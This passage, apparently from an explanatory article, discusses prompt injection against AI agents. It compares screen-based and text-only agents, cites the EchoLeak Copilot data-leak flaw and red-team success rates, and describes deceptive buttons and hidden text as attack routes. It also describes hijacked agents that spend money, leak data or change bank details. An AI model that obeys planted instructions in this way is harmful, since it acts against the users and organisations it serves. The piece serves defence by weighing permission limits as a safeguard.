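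Restricting an agent's account can prevent harm even when nobody notices an attack. An agent without access to a digital wallet can't spend the money in it, however persuasive the planted instruction. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI left Astra off by default for business customers, whose administrators can limit which websites and programs it may use and whether it may upload or download files. These limits don't come with a success rate, but their effect is easy to predict. They also block legitimate tasks, since an agent that can't make payments can't pay an invoice.

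### Compared with agents that only read text

Prompt injection can work on agents without vision. Cross cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data without any action by the user. Copilot could encounter the planted instructions in ordinary text. A text-only agent that browses the web faces the same risk on every page, and one that runs code can do more damage faster, because a single command can copy or delete thousands of files.

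Anthropic's test results don't support a general rule that agents using screens are easier to hijack than agents using text. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a coding environment and a 17.8% success rate on a graphical interface. VentureBeat presents this as the same attack failing in one setting and succeeding in the other. However, Anthropic's September tests used separate scenarios for the two settings, with attackers trained on each. If the February tests did too, the gap may come from the tasks or the attackers as much as from the screen. In the September tests, attacks succeeded more often in coding than on the graphical interface, largely because the coding requests went to an older model.

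The screen adds some dangers of its own. An attacker can put words where a text filter won't find them, or deceive an agent without giving it any instruction, for example with a false "Download" button. An agent working from a screenshot sees only the button's appearance, although the page's underlying text might show that it leads to an unfamiliar site. But an agent that reads the underlying text can encounter planted instructions that never appear on the screen.

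The larger difference is usually what a hijacked agent can access. With an employee's login, it could change a supplier's bank details, which a read-only API connection would prevent. When old software has no API, its owner can still give the agent a separate login with fewer permissions if the software allows it.
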